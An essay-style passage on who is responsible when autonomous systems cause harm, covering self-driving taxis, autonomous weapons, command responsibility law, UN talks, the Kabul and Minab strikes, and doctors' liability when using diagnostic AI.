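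It's also doubtful that the engineer's obligation comes from uncertainty about her part in the death, as Goetze argues. If an inquiry established that her choice of training images made the difference, although she chose them with care, her part would be much clearer and her reason to answer the widow would surely become stronger. If the inquiry found instead that a supplier's camera had misted over, her reason would become weaker. Either finding would reduce the uncertainty, but her obligation would change with the size of her contribution.

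That brings Goetze close to Kiener's strict answerability, which also depends on having contributed to the harm. But Goetze's view has an advantage when the system does something good. An engineer whose taxi swerves to avoid a child may take some credit for it, as a parent might for a kind son. This seems more natural than praising a general for mercy she never ordered.

### Why not her boss?

Goetze reviews earlier proposals to make software developers responsible through professional codes, and finds in them a sensible reason for choosing developers over their bosses. Developers are best placed to judge whether a system is fit for its purpose, watch how it performs and stop it if necessary. But if, for example, a senior manager insists on releasing an unreliable system after the technical staff have warned against it, the manager is the better person to hold responsible.

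Goetze points out that this reason is incomplete, because being well placed to do something doesn't show that the burden is fairly yours. Entanglement is meant to show why it is. But it can't single out the engineer, since Goetze also thinks that the soldiers and politicians who use an autonomous weapon are entangled with it. The fleet manager and the executive would likewise be entangled with the taxi, so they too would have a reason to take responsibility.

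The codes also have little force. A doctor or lawyer found guilty of malpractice can lose the right to practise, but a computing professional expelled from her association can keep working.

### What the named engineer would have to do

Goetze writes that after a harm, developers might owe an apology, compensation if possible, an account of what happened, changes to the system, and a review of how they build such systems. If the company named one engineer, each of these would take a fairly specific form.

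The engineer would have to explain to the widow, in ordinary language, how the taxi detects people and what it did on the night of the crash. Most importantly, she would have to explain her own decision that the network was ready. She could say how many night-time scenes the team had tested and why they thought this was enough. If there are forty engineers, the one who made that decision is probably the right one to name, because she was the last to judge what the network had learned before others began to rely on it.

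Her apology should be for her part in the man's death. She shouldn't say that she was careless if she wasn't. She can hardly pay compensation out of her salary, so her duty here is presumably to press the company to offer it. (Who is legally liable for the crash is a separate matter.)

The remaining duties are technical. She would add people with bulky loads to the training images, retest the network and check whether the change had made it worse at recognising anyone else. The review would cover why nobody had thought of such cases. One reason might be that the team collected its test scenes during office hours, when few people move house on foot. Goetze adds that the developers of an autonomous weapon might have to go further, by giving up their military contracts or campaigning against such weapons.

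She can't do most of this on her own authority. She needs the taxi's records, permission to talk to the family and enough time away from other projects. She also needs somebody to listen if she says the taxis should stay off unlit roads until she has finished. If the company's lawyers tell her to say nothing, she can't answer for the harm even though she has been named.

If she has left the company by the time of the crash, she can still explain and apologise, but she can no longer change the network. The company should then name a successor to make the repairs, who would have little to apologise for. So the duties that Goetze groups together don't always belong to the same person.

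### Is someone responsible already?

The proposals of Kiener in 2022 and Goetze both start by granting that ordinary responsibility may run out. Johannes Himmelreich denied in 2019 that a lack of control makes it run out for commanders. He defines control quite strictly. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order she could give such that:

- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in every relevantly similar situation;
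- if she didn't give it, the outcome wouldn't occur in any of them.

By this test, the officer who sends out Sparrow's aircraft doesn't control whether it bombs this particular platoon. If things had been slightly different, the same order might have led it to another target or to none. But she does control whether the aircraft goes out and possibly bombs someone, which Himmelreich calls a probabilistic outcome. (The law has its own tests of what a commander controls.)

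He sets out the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The commander didn't control the bombing of the platoon.
2. People are responsible only for what they control.
3. The commander is responsible for the bombing of the platoon.

Some philosophers would give up the first claim by defining control more loosely, and others would give up the second, for example because they accept moral luck. Himmelreich gives up the third. He thinks the commander is responsible for taking a risk, and that this is most of what people mean when they call her responsible for the bombing. He compares her to a killer whose machine kills one of two captives at random. The killer doesn't control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that.

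The killer wants one of them to die, whereas the commander did not want anyone who had surrendered to die. Himmelreich addresses this difference with another example, in which the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is dangerous, and both the climber and a ranger die. The team's head may not be to blame, but people can ask her to justify the risk she took.

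This argument is convincing about answerability, but it achieves less than it may appear to. "The aircraft goes out and bombs something or nothing" covers everything that could happen after the launch, so controlling that outcome amounts to controlling the launch, which Sparrow never denied the commander could do. Himmelreich holds that she has to answer for launching the aircraft, but leaves open when she would also be blameworthy. The platoon's families may accept all this and still say that nobody is responsible for the decision to attack men who had surrendered.

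Marcus Schulzke's 2013 proposal spreads responsibility over the whole hierarchy. Armies already divide responsibility between ranks, and he thinks they can do the same with autonomous weapons. In his view, developers are responsible for how they make the weapon, and commanders for the conditions under which it fights. This describes well how several people can each be at fault for one massacre. But Schulzke bases the commanders' responsibility on negligence or worse, so nobody is to blame if everyone took due care.

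How often that happens depends on what due care requires. In the undergraduate prize essay *Why the Responsibility Gap is Not a Compelling Objection*, Rao (2023) proposes a useful test. Developers are responsible if a weapon failed in a known way that they hadn't ruled out with enough confidence, such as mistaking civilians for soldiers, even if they couldn't have predicted the exact failure. On this test, the taxi's engineers may be at fault after all if others in the field had already reported that networks often miss people with unusual outlines. Rao concedes that some freak accidents will remain but argues that they are no more troubling than a gun that misfires.

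Daniel Tigard denies that there is a technological responsibility gap. In 2020 he argued that responsibility is a flexible practice, made up of several ways of responding to people, and that it can adapt to new technology. For instance, it may still make sense to demand reasons when resentment is out of place. He fairly warns against treating the absence of blame as the absence of all responsibility. But his argument won't satisfy someone who thinks that blame in particular is missing, so the dispute is partly about what should count as responsibility.

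### Too many people to ask

Kiener now thinks there is no gap in answerability either. In his example of a fatal crash, software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and users all contributed, and all had some obligation to guard against crashes. He adds executives, who have to keep commercial aims from overriding safety. He therefore expects an abundance of answerable people.

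Kiener thinks people can owe an answer for a harm even if each of them did only a little to cause it. In one example, Carol's software speeds a car up when the road seems clear, but sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for clear weather. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener thinks both Carol and Dan have to answer for all of it, because one person's responsibility doesn't shrink when others are responsible too. If Carol had told the victims that the crash had nothing to do with her, she would have wronged them just as the lorry driver would.

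He does exclude people whose contribution never took effect. Suppose Dan's settings made the car speed up, and without them a fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same a moment later. Then only Dan is answerable, because the fault in Carol's system played no part in the crash.

This narrows the list somewhat, but the student who drew boxes around pedestrians would still be on it, because her work went into the network and she had an obligation to do it carefully. It is hard to believe that the widow could demand an answer from her. Kiener could say that she owes one but that her obligation is weak, because he thinks a smaller contribution may make the duty to answer less pressing. But her answer would be that she labelled the images she was given, and the widow could hear many such answers without learning why her husband died.

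The passenger in the back seat also seems to be on the list. He contributed by booking the taxi, which brought it to that road, and Kiener assumes that everyone who helps to develop or use an AI system has a general obligation to guard against the harms it may cause, such as hitting a pedestrian. That obligation makes sense for a user who is supposed to stay alert and take over, but it is much less clear what a passenger without controls could do to meet it.

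### From creating responsibility to choosing who answers

If many people are already answerable, the company needs to name one person so that the widow knows whom to call, not to create responsibility that would otherwise be missing.

In 2022 Kiener briefly suggested that people who deny responsibility gaps could think of this as a transfer, in which one person becomes the main holder of a responsibility previously spread over a group. But a transfer suggests that everyone else is no longer responsible. His later account is better because the named person gives others permission to hold her answerable, while her colleagues owe as much as they did before. In his 2025 book, Kiener draws on waivers of state immunity. A state normally cannot be sued in another country's courts, but it can waive this protection. The waiver removes an objection to hearing the case without making the claim against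 the state true. Similarly, the engineer gives up the objection that the widow might just as well have asked someone else.

Who can be named also depends on whether acceptance creates responsibility or only selects someone who is already answerable. If it creates responsibility, a company could name anyone who was involved and willing, even someone like Carol in the case where her faulty backup played no part in the crash.

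But victims may not always need the engineer's permission. Kiener worries that singling people out would be arbitrary, yet he also says it may be appropriate to approach those with a greater degree of responsibility first. If the engineer contributed far more than the others, the widow has a good reason to start with her, so the engineer can't complain that the choice was arbitrary. Permission matters mainly when several people contributed about equally.

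It can be hard to say who contributed more. Kiener notes that theories of causation disagree even about simple cases. On one theory, causing something means transferring energy to it, so Carol and Dan each did less than someone whose action was enough to cause the crash alone. On another, it means making a difference. The crash needed both Carol and Dan, so each did more than someone whose action was enough alone but who acted alongside a second sufficient cause. A widow shouldn't have to settle this before she knows whom to call, which is a good practical argument for naming someone.

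An official inquiry can also question far more people than a family can. It could hear from the engineer, the fleet manager and thirty others in a month. That makes the abundance more manageable than Kiener suggests, at least after serious accidents. However, people who answer to an inquiry haven't necessarily answered to the family.

### Why a person and not the company?

Isaac Taylor argues that groups such as states and companies can be responsible for what autonomous weapons do even when no individual is. A company's decision procedures can produce a policy that no employee chose. Suppose one department of a self-driving taxi company sets a launch date, another sets the testing budget, and a third accepts whatever testing fits. Each decision may be reasonable by itself, yet the company releases a taxi that has had too little testing at night. The company is then at fault, although an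 inquiry might clear every employee.

It is also better equipped to make amends. It has money, keeps records, and will still be there when the engineer has retired.

One reply is that a group can be responsible only if its members share an intention, as people do when they carry a piano together. The taxi company, the maker of its cameras, the firm that drew its maps and the city that licensed it had no common plan and may not even have known about each other. This is a serious problem for holding them all responsible as one group. It is less of a problem for holding the taxi company alone responsible, because the company can act on a policy its board adopted even if most employees disagree with it or have never read it.

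A deeper difficulty is that companies may not be moral agents. Himmelreich notes that responsibility gaps can arise for groups as well as machines, since both may be able to act on something like beliefs and aims without being able to bear responsibility. If that is true of the taxi company, blaming it for what its taxi did would replace one agent that can't be responsible with another. This matters less if the company only has to give an answer, because its minutes can show why it chose its testing budget, and it can commit to a larger one.

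Yet the widow may want more than minutes. A company can't feel remorse for her husband's death, and an apology from its press office may sound impersonal. Someone who helped make the taxi can say what she decided and how she thinks about it now. It is probably best for the company to owe the answer and for a named person who took part in the decisions to give it.

Naming the engineer could hide other people's part in the harm. Reporters like stories about one person, and managers whose budget cuts shortened the tests will be happy to be left out. The family may stop asking questions after hearing from her. If she doesn't know why the company cut the budget, she can't tell them, and they may never learn that it did. A company that names her should also publish who made the other important decisions, and those people should have to answer when she refers the widow to them.

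## What happens to the commander when the weapon kills the wrong people?

Military law can already punish a commander for killings she neither carried out nor ordered, under the doctrine of command responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens treat this doctrine as a precedent for the blank check. But courts developed it for commanders of people, and it applies poorly to Sparrow's aircraft.

The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, word the doctrine somewhat differently. In either version a prosecutor has to prove roughly four things:

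1. The accused was the superior of someone who committed a crime.
2. She had effective control over that person, which means she was actually able to prevent or punish the crime.
3. She knew, or had reason to know, that the person was about to commit the crime or had already committed it.
4. She failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or to punish the person.

Suppose an infantry company shoots the surrendering platoon. Two days earlier, the general had read a report that the same company had killed prisoners, but she left its captain in charge. A court could convict her on these facts even if she was asleep a hundred miles away during the shooting.

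If the aircraft bombs the platoon, the prosecutor fails at the first step, because no subordinate has committed a crime. Killing soldiers who have surrendered is a war crime, but only someone with the required state of mind can commit one, and the International Criminal Court tries only human beings. Alessandra Spadaro put the objection in the title of a 2023 article, *A Weapon is No Subordinate*. The captain who launched the aircraft on the general's orders is a human subordinate, but if he took due care and never meant to attack anyone who had surrendered, he committed no crime for the general to answer for.

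Effective control is less of an obstacle. Himmelreich asks whether a commander's order determines the outcome, while courts ask what she could have done about the offender. The general could have called the aircraft back by radio, so she arguably had control until the enemy jammed the link. But she could never have punished the aircraft if Sparrow is right that grounding or scrapping a machine doesn't punish it.

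As for knowledge, the appeal judges in the Yugoslavia tribunal's Čelebići case said that a commander may be put on notice by learning that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or were drinking before a mission. A report that the aircraft had treated white flags as a trick during exercises would be comparable. Knowing only that learning systems sometimes do surprising things is more like knowing that soldiers sometimes commit crimes, which every general knows and no court would treat as grounds for conviction.

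The general may not have failed to act, either. She couldn't prevent an attack that nobody foresaw, and afterwards she can ground the other aircraft, preserve the records and report the deaths. If she instead sends an identical aircraft against another army about to surrender, she clearly does wrong. But the aircraft still isn't a subordinate, so the prosecutor would have to charge her with something she did herself.

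A legislature could declare that autonomous weapons count as subordinates under command responsibility. The prosecutor would still have to show that the general was at fault, meaning that she had reason to expect the attack and didn't do what she reasonably could. So even the extended doctrine wouldn't apply to a general who took every precaution, which is the case the blank check is supposed to cover.

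### Charging the general with her own decision

It seems more natural to treat launching the aircraft as the general's crime, if she committed one. The prosecutor then doesn't have to identify a subordinate who committed a crime, and the trial can focus on what the general knew about the weapon and why she used it anyway.

The international lawyer Marta Bo notes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that war crimes in the conduct of hostilities currently require direct intent. Suppose the general had read the report about the white flags, thought there was perhaps one chance in ten that the aircraft would attack men who had surrendered, and launched it to save time. She would have been reckless, but she may not have committed a war crime, because she didn't want those men to die.

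Bo thinks courts will probably start asking whether the accused could foresee and understand the risk of unintended harm, not only whether she intended harm. Bo also expects courts to deal with omissions more often, because a person who supervises a machine is more likely to cause harm by failing to stop it than by attacking someone herself.

There are two further obstacles. The first is whether the attack was the general's act at all. Paola Gaeta has questioned this for attacks that result from a failure in the weapon's AI. The second is causation. If the weapon selects its own target hours after launch, a court has to decide whether that selection was foreseeable enough for the deaths to be her doing. Bo thinks that nobody may be able to carry out such a test with some opaque systems.

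An army can also charge a commander under its own military code, which may be less demanding. American military law, for example, punishes dereliction of duty, and negligence can be enough for a conviction. That charge would fit the reckless general fairly well, since she neglected a warning that her post required her to take seriously. But it carries much less stigma than a war crimes charge, and the platoon's families may think it far too mild.

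A rule against reckless deployment would therefore deal with the case of the white flags better than command responsibility does, but the general whose tests had gone well would be innocent under either kind of law.

### Heller and Bo on whether the gap is new

Kevin Jon Heller, another international lawyer, argued in 2023 that critics overstate this problem. As Bo reports his view, human warfare already has an accountability gap. If a reliable cruise missile malfunctions and kills civilians, or a soldier fires on a vehicle he sincerely mistakes for an enemy tank, nobody has committed a crime. Heller thinks autonomous weapons are a concern only if they make this gap larger. He expects them to make it smaller by misidentifying fewer targets than tired, frightened or angry people do.

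Whether an autonomous weapon widens the responsibility gap depends on how we measure the gap. Suppose human crews carry out ten wrongful strikes in every thousand, and somebody is criminally liable for four of them. An autonomous weapon carries out only five in every thousand, but nobody is liable for any of them. The weapon does better on Heller's test, because the number of wrongful strikes for which nobody is liable falls from six to five. Sparrow would object to the rise in their proportion, from 60% to 100%.

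The people under the bombs presumably care most about the total number of strikes, which has fallen from ten to five. It would be strange to tell them to prefer ten because some of the pilots might go to prison. But the proportion of strikes that lead to a trial also matters, because if nobody ever faces trial, criminal law gives the army no reason to reduce the five strikes to three.

The first of two main arguments in Bo's 2025 reply is that the existing gap is not inevitable. Prosecutors bring few cases over how armies conduct hostilities, partly because the law focuses on intended harm and partly because governments lack the will to pursue unintended harm. She draws on Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can come to feel blameless. The analyst thinks the commander pressed him for an unrealistically low estimate of casualties, and the commander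 thinks she relied on good information. Calling the result a mistake may hide a failure that somebody could have corrected.

She also objects that nobody can make the comparison that Heller's test requires. Armies mostly use AI in teams where software proposes targets and people approve them, so it's often impossible to say whether a person or the software caused an error. There are few statistics on human targeting errors to compare with the machine's. A weapon's accuracy rate also comes from test data, and war keeps producing situations that the data didn't include.

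Bo is right that the claim of superior accuracy lacks evidence, but that also makes it hard for critics to show that autonomous weapons will widen the gap. Her point about existing practice seems more important, because if the present gap partly results from weak enforcement, doing no worse than the present is a low standard.

Heller's comparison also doesn't cover deliberate attacks. Both of his examples are accidents, but Sparrow's aircraft means to attack the platoon. If it replaces a human pilot who would have done the same, it removes someone who would have been culpable. This may not matter much yet for real weapons. Bo notes that many states acknowledge how hard it is to train a system to recognise people who are surrendering or wounded. A real weapon would therefore be more likely to bomb the platoon because it mistook the men for fighters, which is closer to the case of the soldier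 and the tank.

### What the American directive asks

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), by a former official whose office revised the directive, explains that senior leaders must review certain autonomous weapons before they enter the acquisition process and again before anyone uses them in the field. The leaders check that each weapon works as it should and complies with American law.

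The same article points out that the directive does not require a human in the loop, contrary to widespread belief. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). A general might exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to send the aircraft, while the machine selects each target. The directive also requires people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

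The directive identifies people by what they do and gives them duties of care, but it doesn't make any of them accept blame for whatever the weapon does. If the general and the reviewers all did their jobs properly and the aircraft still bombed the platoon, nobody would have broken the directive.

The policy may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump signed a new memorandum. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, but no new version had appeared publicly by late November, so the 2023 text still appears to be in force.

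NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine approved in April 2026, in which the Pentagon envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible if the official meant current practice and the doctrine describes the future. In that future, however, the named officer would be "on the loop", monitoring the system and making fewer decisions, but might still be just as accountable for the results.

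### What the UN talks have agreed

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles. They agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and they called for a responsible chain of human command and control.

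These principles rule out blaming the computer, but they don't identify which person is responsible, or for what. If nobody was at fault for the deaths in the platoon, declaring that responsibility stays with humans can't put someone at fault, any more than the general's signature could. The principles make better sense as an instruction to keep people in a position to make real decisions and answer for them.

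The talks moved a little closer to a new agreement on 4 September 2026, when the group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus. According to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), the report contains elements for a future international instrument but does not settle whether that instrument would be legally binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with two other campaign groups, urged states to negotiate a treaty based on these elements within a year.

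The Review Conference, which meets every five years, ran in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of the 21st. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this and could block it because the convention works by consensus. The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that the experts will also recommend whether it should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result and noted that 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had supported a call for negotiations the month before.

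Until then, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that the existing law of war still applies to them, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take feasible precautions. The general therefore has legal duties when she launches the aircraft, but no treaty makes her answerable for its unforeseen acts.

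### Kabul, August 2021

How an army treats its officers after a mistaken attack may matter more than the wording of its rules. On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. One of the three adults, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. The Pentagon first said the strike had been necessary to stop an Islamic State attack on American troops, but in September it called the strike a tragic mistake.

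General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed Central Command, apologised and said that he was "fully responsible for this strike". An investigation found no violation of the law but left commanders to decide whether to reprimand or demote anyone. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, gave that decision to McKenzie and the general in charge of special operations. They recommended punishing nobody, and in December Austin agreed.

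Chomanski uses the case against the moral gambit, in which people voluntarily accept responsibility for a weapon's unforeseen effects. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. If an officer is responsible for serious harm, he should face some adverse consequence for it, unless there is an excellent reason why not. The consequence needn't be a legal one.
2. Armed forces seldom impose such consequences on their own members for harming civilians.
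3. An officer who expects no consequences has less reason to be careful, so he will use autonomous weapons too readily.
4. The gambit will therefore often produce only the nominal responsibility that Taddeo and Blanchard wanted to avoid.

Chomanski supports the second step not only with Kabul but also with a 2014 Amnesty International report on Afghanistan. It found that the American system depended on soldiers to report possible crimes by their own side, and that commanders decided whether a case went to trial even when their own judgement might come into question. He doubts that anyone outside the military will make up for this, because voters and politicians know little about military operations and only ten reporters covered the Pentagon full time in 2010.

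Part of the Amnesty report is now out of date, because independent military prosecutors decide whether to bring charges of murder, manslaughter and certain other serious crimes for offences committed since the end of 2023. But they may not treat a mistaken air strike as a crime, and the chain of command still decides on reprimands and demotions.

The decision to punish nobody over the Kabul strike may have been right, but it is harder to trust because two senior commanders recommended it, and one of them had just declared himself responsible. The investigation's finding also concerned violations of law, so it does not rule out carelessness that broke no law.

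The case isn't a direct test of the gambit, either, because people chose the target and controlled the drone, and no officer had accepted responsibility for the strike beforehand. Chomanski could fairly reply that this strengthens his point. If an army punishes nobody when its own people choose the wrong man, it is unlikely to punish an officer whose drone did something she didn't expect.

McKenzie's statement is the most relevant part of the case for proposals to close the gap by having someone accept responsibility, because a named commander did so publicly and without reservation. The families got an apology and some explanation. But he kept his command until he retired the following spring, and no one penalized him. Chomanski grants that responsibility can still weigh on a person's conscience, and that outsiders can blame an officer whom the army has not punished. But the proposal is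 also meant to make officers choose more carefully.

### The school in Minab

In 2024 an anonymous source told +972 Magazine about Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. As Bo recounts it, the source said that staff often served as a rubber stamp and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. A person approved each strike, so Lavender isn't an autonomous weapon. But if the source is right, whoever approved a strike could have told the victims' families very little about why.

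In a better-documented case, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab on 28 February 2026, at the start of the war with Iran. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* puts the number of children killed at 123, while a UN-backed fact-finding mission counted more than 150 dead in all. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what follows comes from officials who described it anonymously to Bloomberg.

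The site of the Minab school had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images showed walls, separate entrances and a playground, and an analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019. But as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* explains, the analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the school as a military facility.

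The attack plan left little time to find errors in the intelligence. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, staff used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which brings together intelligence for planners, to do hours of work on target lists in minutes. Some of them expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir said it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had cut the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

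There is no evidence that an AI system decided to attack the school. The head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when. The Minab attack therefore isn't a responsibility gap in the sense used in this debate. Officials described it as a series of preventable lapses, which suggests that several people were at fault and that the difficulty is dividing the blame among them.

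The strike fits the pattern Bo takes from Hathaway and Khan. The analyst had recorded what they saw, the planners trusted the database and the software, and whoever approved the strike trusted the planners. Command responsibility would be hard to apply because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and perhaps none of these people individually did anything bad enough to qualify. The UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, but that finding concerns a state. A prosecutor would still have to prove a case against an individual.

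None of these accounts mentions any punishment. This is consistent with Chomanski's view but doesn't confirm it, since an unpublished investigation may still lead to punishment. If it does, the officer who approved the strike is the obvious person to punish. Stopping there would be a poor result, because the decisions to shorten the review and cut the staff probably did at least as much to cause the strike.

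### Drug approval and the fear of blame

Chomanski's second objection starts from the opposite assumption, that armies do punish officers who take the gambit and lose. He thinks officers might then become too cautious.

He compares them to officials at the US Food and Drug Administration. If the agency approves a drug that kills people, newspapers report the victims' names. If it approves a life-saving drug two years too late, more people may die, but hardly anyone knows who they were. So the officials have a reason to delay even when delay does more harm.

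Chomanski takes an example from Henry Miller, who led the FDA's review of genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. Miller's team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Miller waited until the supervisor went on holiday and persuaded the supervisor's boss to sign.

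In Chomanski's military version, an officer called Kay can use an autonomous weapon in a situation where the analysis clearly favours it. But an ethics audit of the system is almost finished, and her army usually waits for such audits. Kay will be harshly blamed for her haste if she launches and something goes wrong, whereas nobody will blame her for waiting. So she waits, and people die whom the weapon might have saved.

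Suppose the major from the earlier example can send her drone to destroy rocket launchers that are about to fire on a town. The drone will probably succeed, but it may stray and hit a crowded road.

| The major's choice | Chance | Lives, compared with not launching | Blame for the major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches, and the drone works | 0.95 | 10 saved | None |
| Launches, and the drone strays | 0.05 | 20 lost | Severe |
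| Does not launch | Certain | No difference | None |

Launching would save an expected 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 lives. On this measure, launching would be better if the chance of failure were below one in three. Yet only launching can get the major into trouble. If a hundred officers faced the same choice and all decided not to launch, about 850 more people would die on balance, and nobody would be to blame for their deaths.

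Credit for success could in theory offset blame for failure. An officer who cared only about her own reputation would launch if 0.95 times the credit exceeded 0.05 times the blame, so the credit would need to be only a little more than a nineteenth as large as the blame. Champagne and Tonkens do propose that the person who signs receive praise as well as blame. But the people in the town may never learn that the rockets were aimed at them. If others notice only one success in ten, the credit for each success they notice has to be more than half as large as the blame, and it's hard to imagine an army giving that much credit for a night when nothing seemed to happen.

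This calculation leaves out a lot. It counts all lives equally, although the ten people in the town and the twenty on the road may be on different sides. The law of war also doesn't let a commander trade lives so freely. She may not attack soldiers who have surrendered, for example, however many others she could save. Finally, the figure of 0.05 is assumed, and nobody would know the real figure for a truly unpredictable weapon, so an officer who refuses to launch because she can't estimate the risk isn't being too cautious.

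Chomanski's military evidence for excessive caution is also thin. He cites the 1995 Srebrenica massacre, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys while UN peacekeepers were nearby. The peacekeepers' mandate allowed lethal force only in self-defence. Later missions had wider mandates but still hardly used force. Two lawyers he quotes attribute this partly to a fear of penalties for action rather than inaction, but Chomanski himself says there were many other causes. A peacekeeper whose home government doesn't want casualties is also in a different position from an officer fighting her own country's war.

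### Which of the two worries is more serious?

Fear of blame won't stop an officer from launching if she expects the army to protect her, so the two objections can't both be true of the same officer facing the same decision. They could be true of different decisions, though. An army might forgive an officer for killing foreign civilians but ruin her career for losing an expensive aircraft, which would make her careless about civilian deaths and timid about risking the aircraft.

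At present, at least in the United States, there is more reason to worry about leniency than about excessive caution, because the real sanctions that might make commanders too cautious don't yet exist. The Kabul strike is a documented case of leniency. In Minab, the army put speed ahead of checking, even though the Kabul strike had embarrassed it less than five years before.

The Pentagon is also already discouraging excessive caution. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone equipment. The memorandum tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and requires anyone who rejects a request to give a signed explanation. It shows how an army can make a named person answer for holding back, though it doesn't deal specifically with autonomous weapons. An official like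 Miller's supervisor would have found it harder to refuse if he had needed to give his reason in writing.

An army could avoid both problems by judging the major on what she knew when she decided. She would face no penalty for a launch with a 95% chance of success, even if the drone strayed, but she might face one for ignoring a warning or for letting the rockets fire because she feared for her career. Someone outside her chain of command would have to judge her, or the leniency would return.

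Not counting the accident against the major when she was right to launch would probably produce better decisions than the gambit. But Taddeo and Blanchard couldn't accept this change without giving up their main idea, because the gambit has to count the accident against her even then. The change would remove her reason for excessive caution, but the army would also have to accept that nobody is to blame for the twenty deaths on the road. She could still owe the families an explanation. The army could require her to give one, and to write one whenever she decides not to launch, so that she couldn't avoid all questions by holding back.

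## What does a doctor answer for after following or overruling a diagnostic AI?

Unlike the major, a doctor has a legal duty of care to the person she may harm, so a patient can sue her over a missed tumour without any new rule about machines. Patients already bring such claims, and most of the British claims against radiologists that *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2020) describes were about a tumour that was missed or diagnosed late.

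The doctor can follow the AI's result or overrule it, and the result can be right or wrong. To keep the four combinations comparable, suppose the patient has a tumour in all of them.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor follows it | The AI flags the tumour, she orders a biopsy, and treatment starts in time | The AI flags nothing, she reports the scan as clear, and the tumour grows for a year |
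| The doctor overrules it | The AI flags the tumour, she takes it for an old scar, and it grows for a year | The AI flags nothing, she notices a shadow and orders a biopsy, and treatment starts in time |

### Following an AI that is wrong

A doctor knows how often the AI misses tumours if the hospital has told her, but before she signs her report, she can tell that it has missed a particular tumour only if she can see it herself. Whether she is at fault therefore depends largely on how visible the tumour is on the scan.

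English courts judge doctors by the Bolam test. Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't* explains that the court considers whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted in the same way. If the tumour was a faint shadow behind a rib, and several experienced radiologists testify that they would also have reported the scan as clear, the doctor probably wasn't negligent. If the tumour was obvious, she can't defend herself by saying the AI missed it too, because it was her job to look. Evidence that many colleagues sign such reports without looking wouldn't help her either, because the House of Lords ruled in *Bolitho* (1997) that a court may reject professional opinion that has no logical basis.

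American law is similar, but juries usually decide. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) explains that courts traditionally judge a doctor by the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have. Some states now use the standard of a reasonable doctor instead. Either way, jurors often have to choose between medical experts who contradict each other.

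The case is harder if the AI detects patterns that no doctor can see. The doctor can't check the result by looking at the scan, so she relies on the AI much as she relies on a blood test. The court would have to consider whether it was reasonable to trust this AI for this patient. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a system that recommends diabetes treatments and is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. The clinician may not know about this flaw. If the hospital or the manufacturer knew and didn't tell her, they are at fault and she isn't.

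Even a negligent doctor may not have to pay compensation. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor carelessly dismissed a cancerous lump as harmless, which delayed treatment by about nine months. The patient's chance of a cure fell from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords refused him compensation for the lost chance because he would probably not have been cured anyway. The doctor still owed an explanation for his mistake, even though he was not liable.

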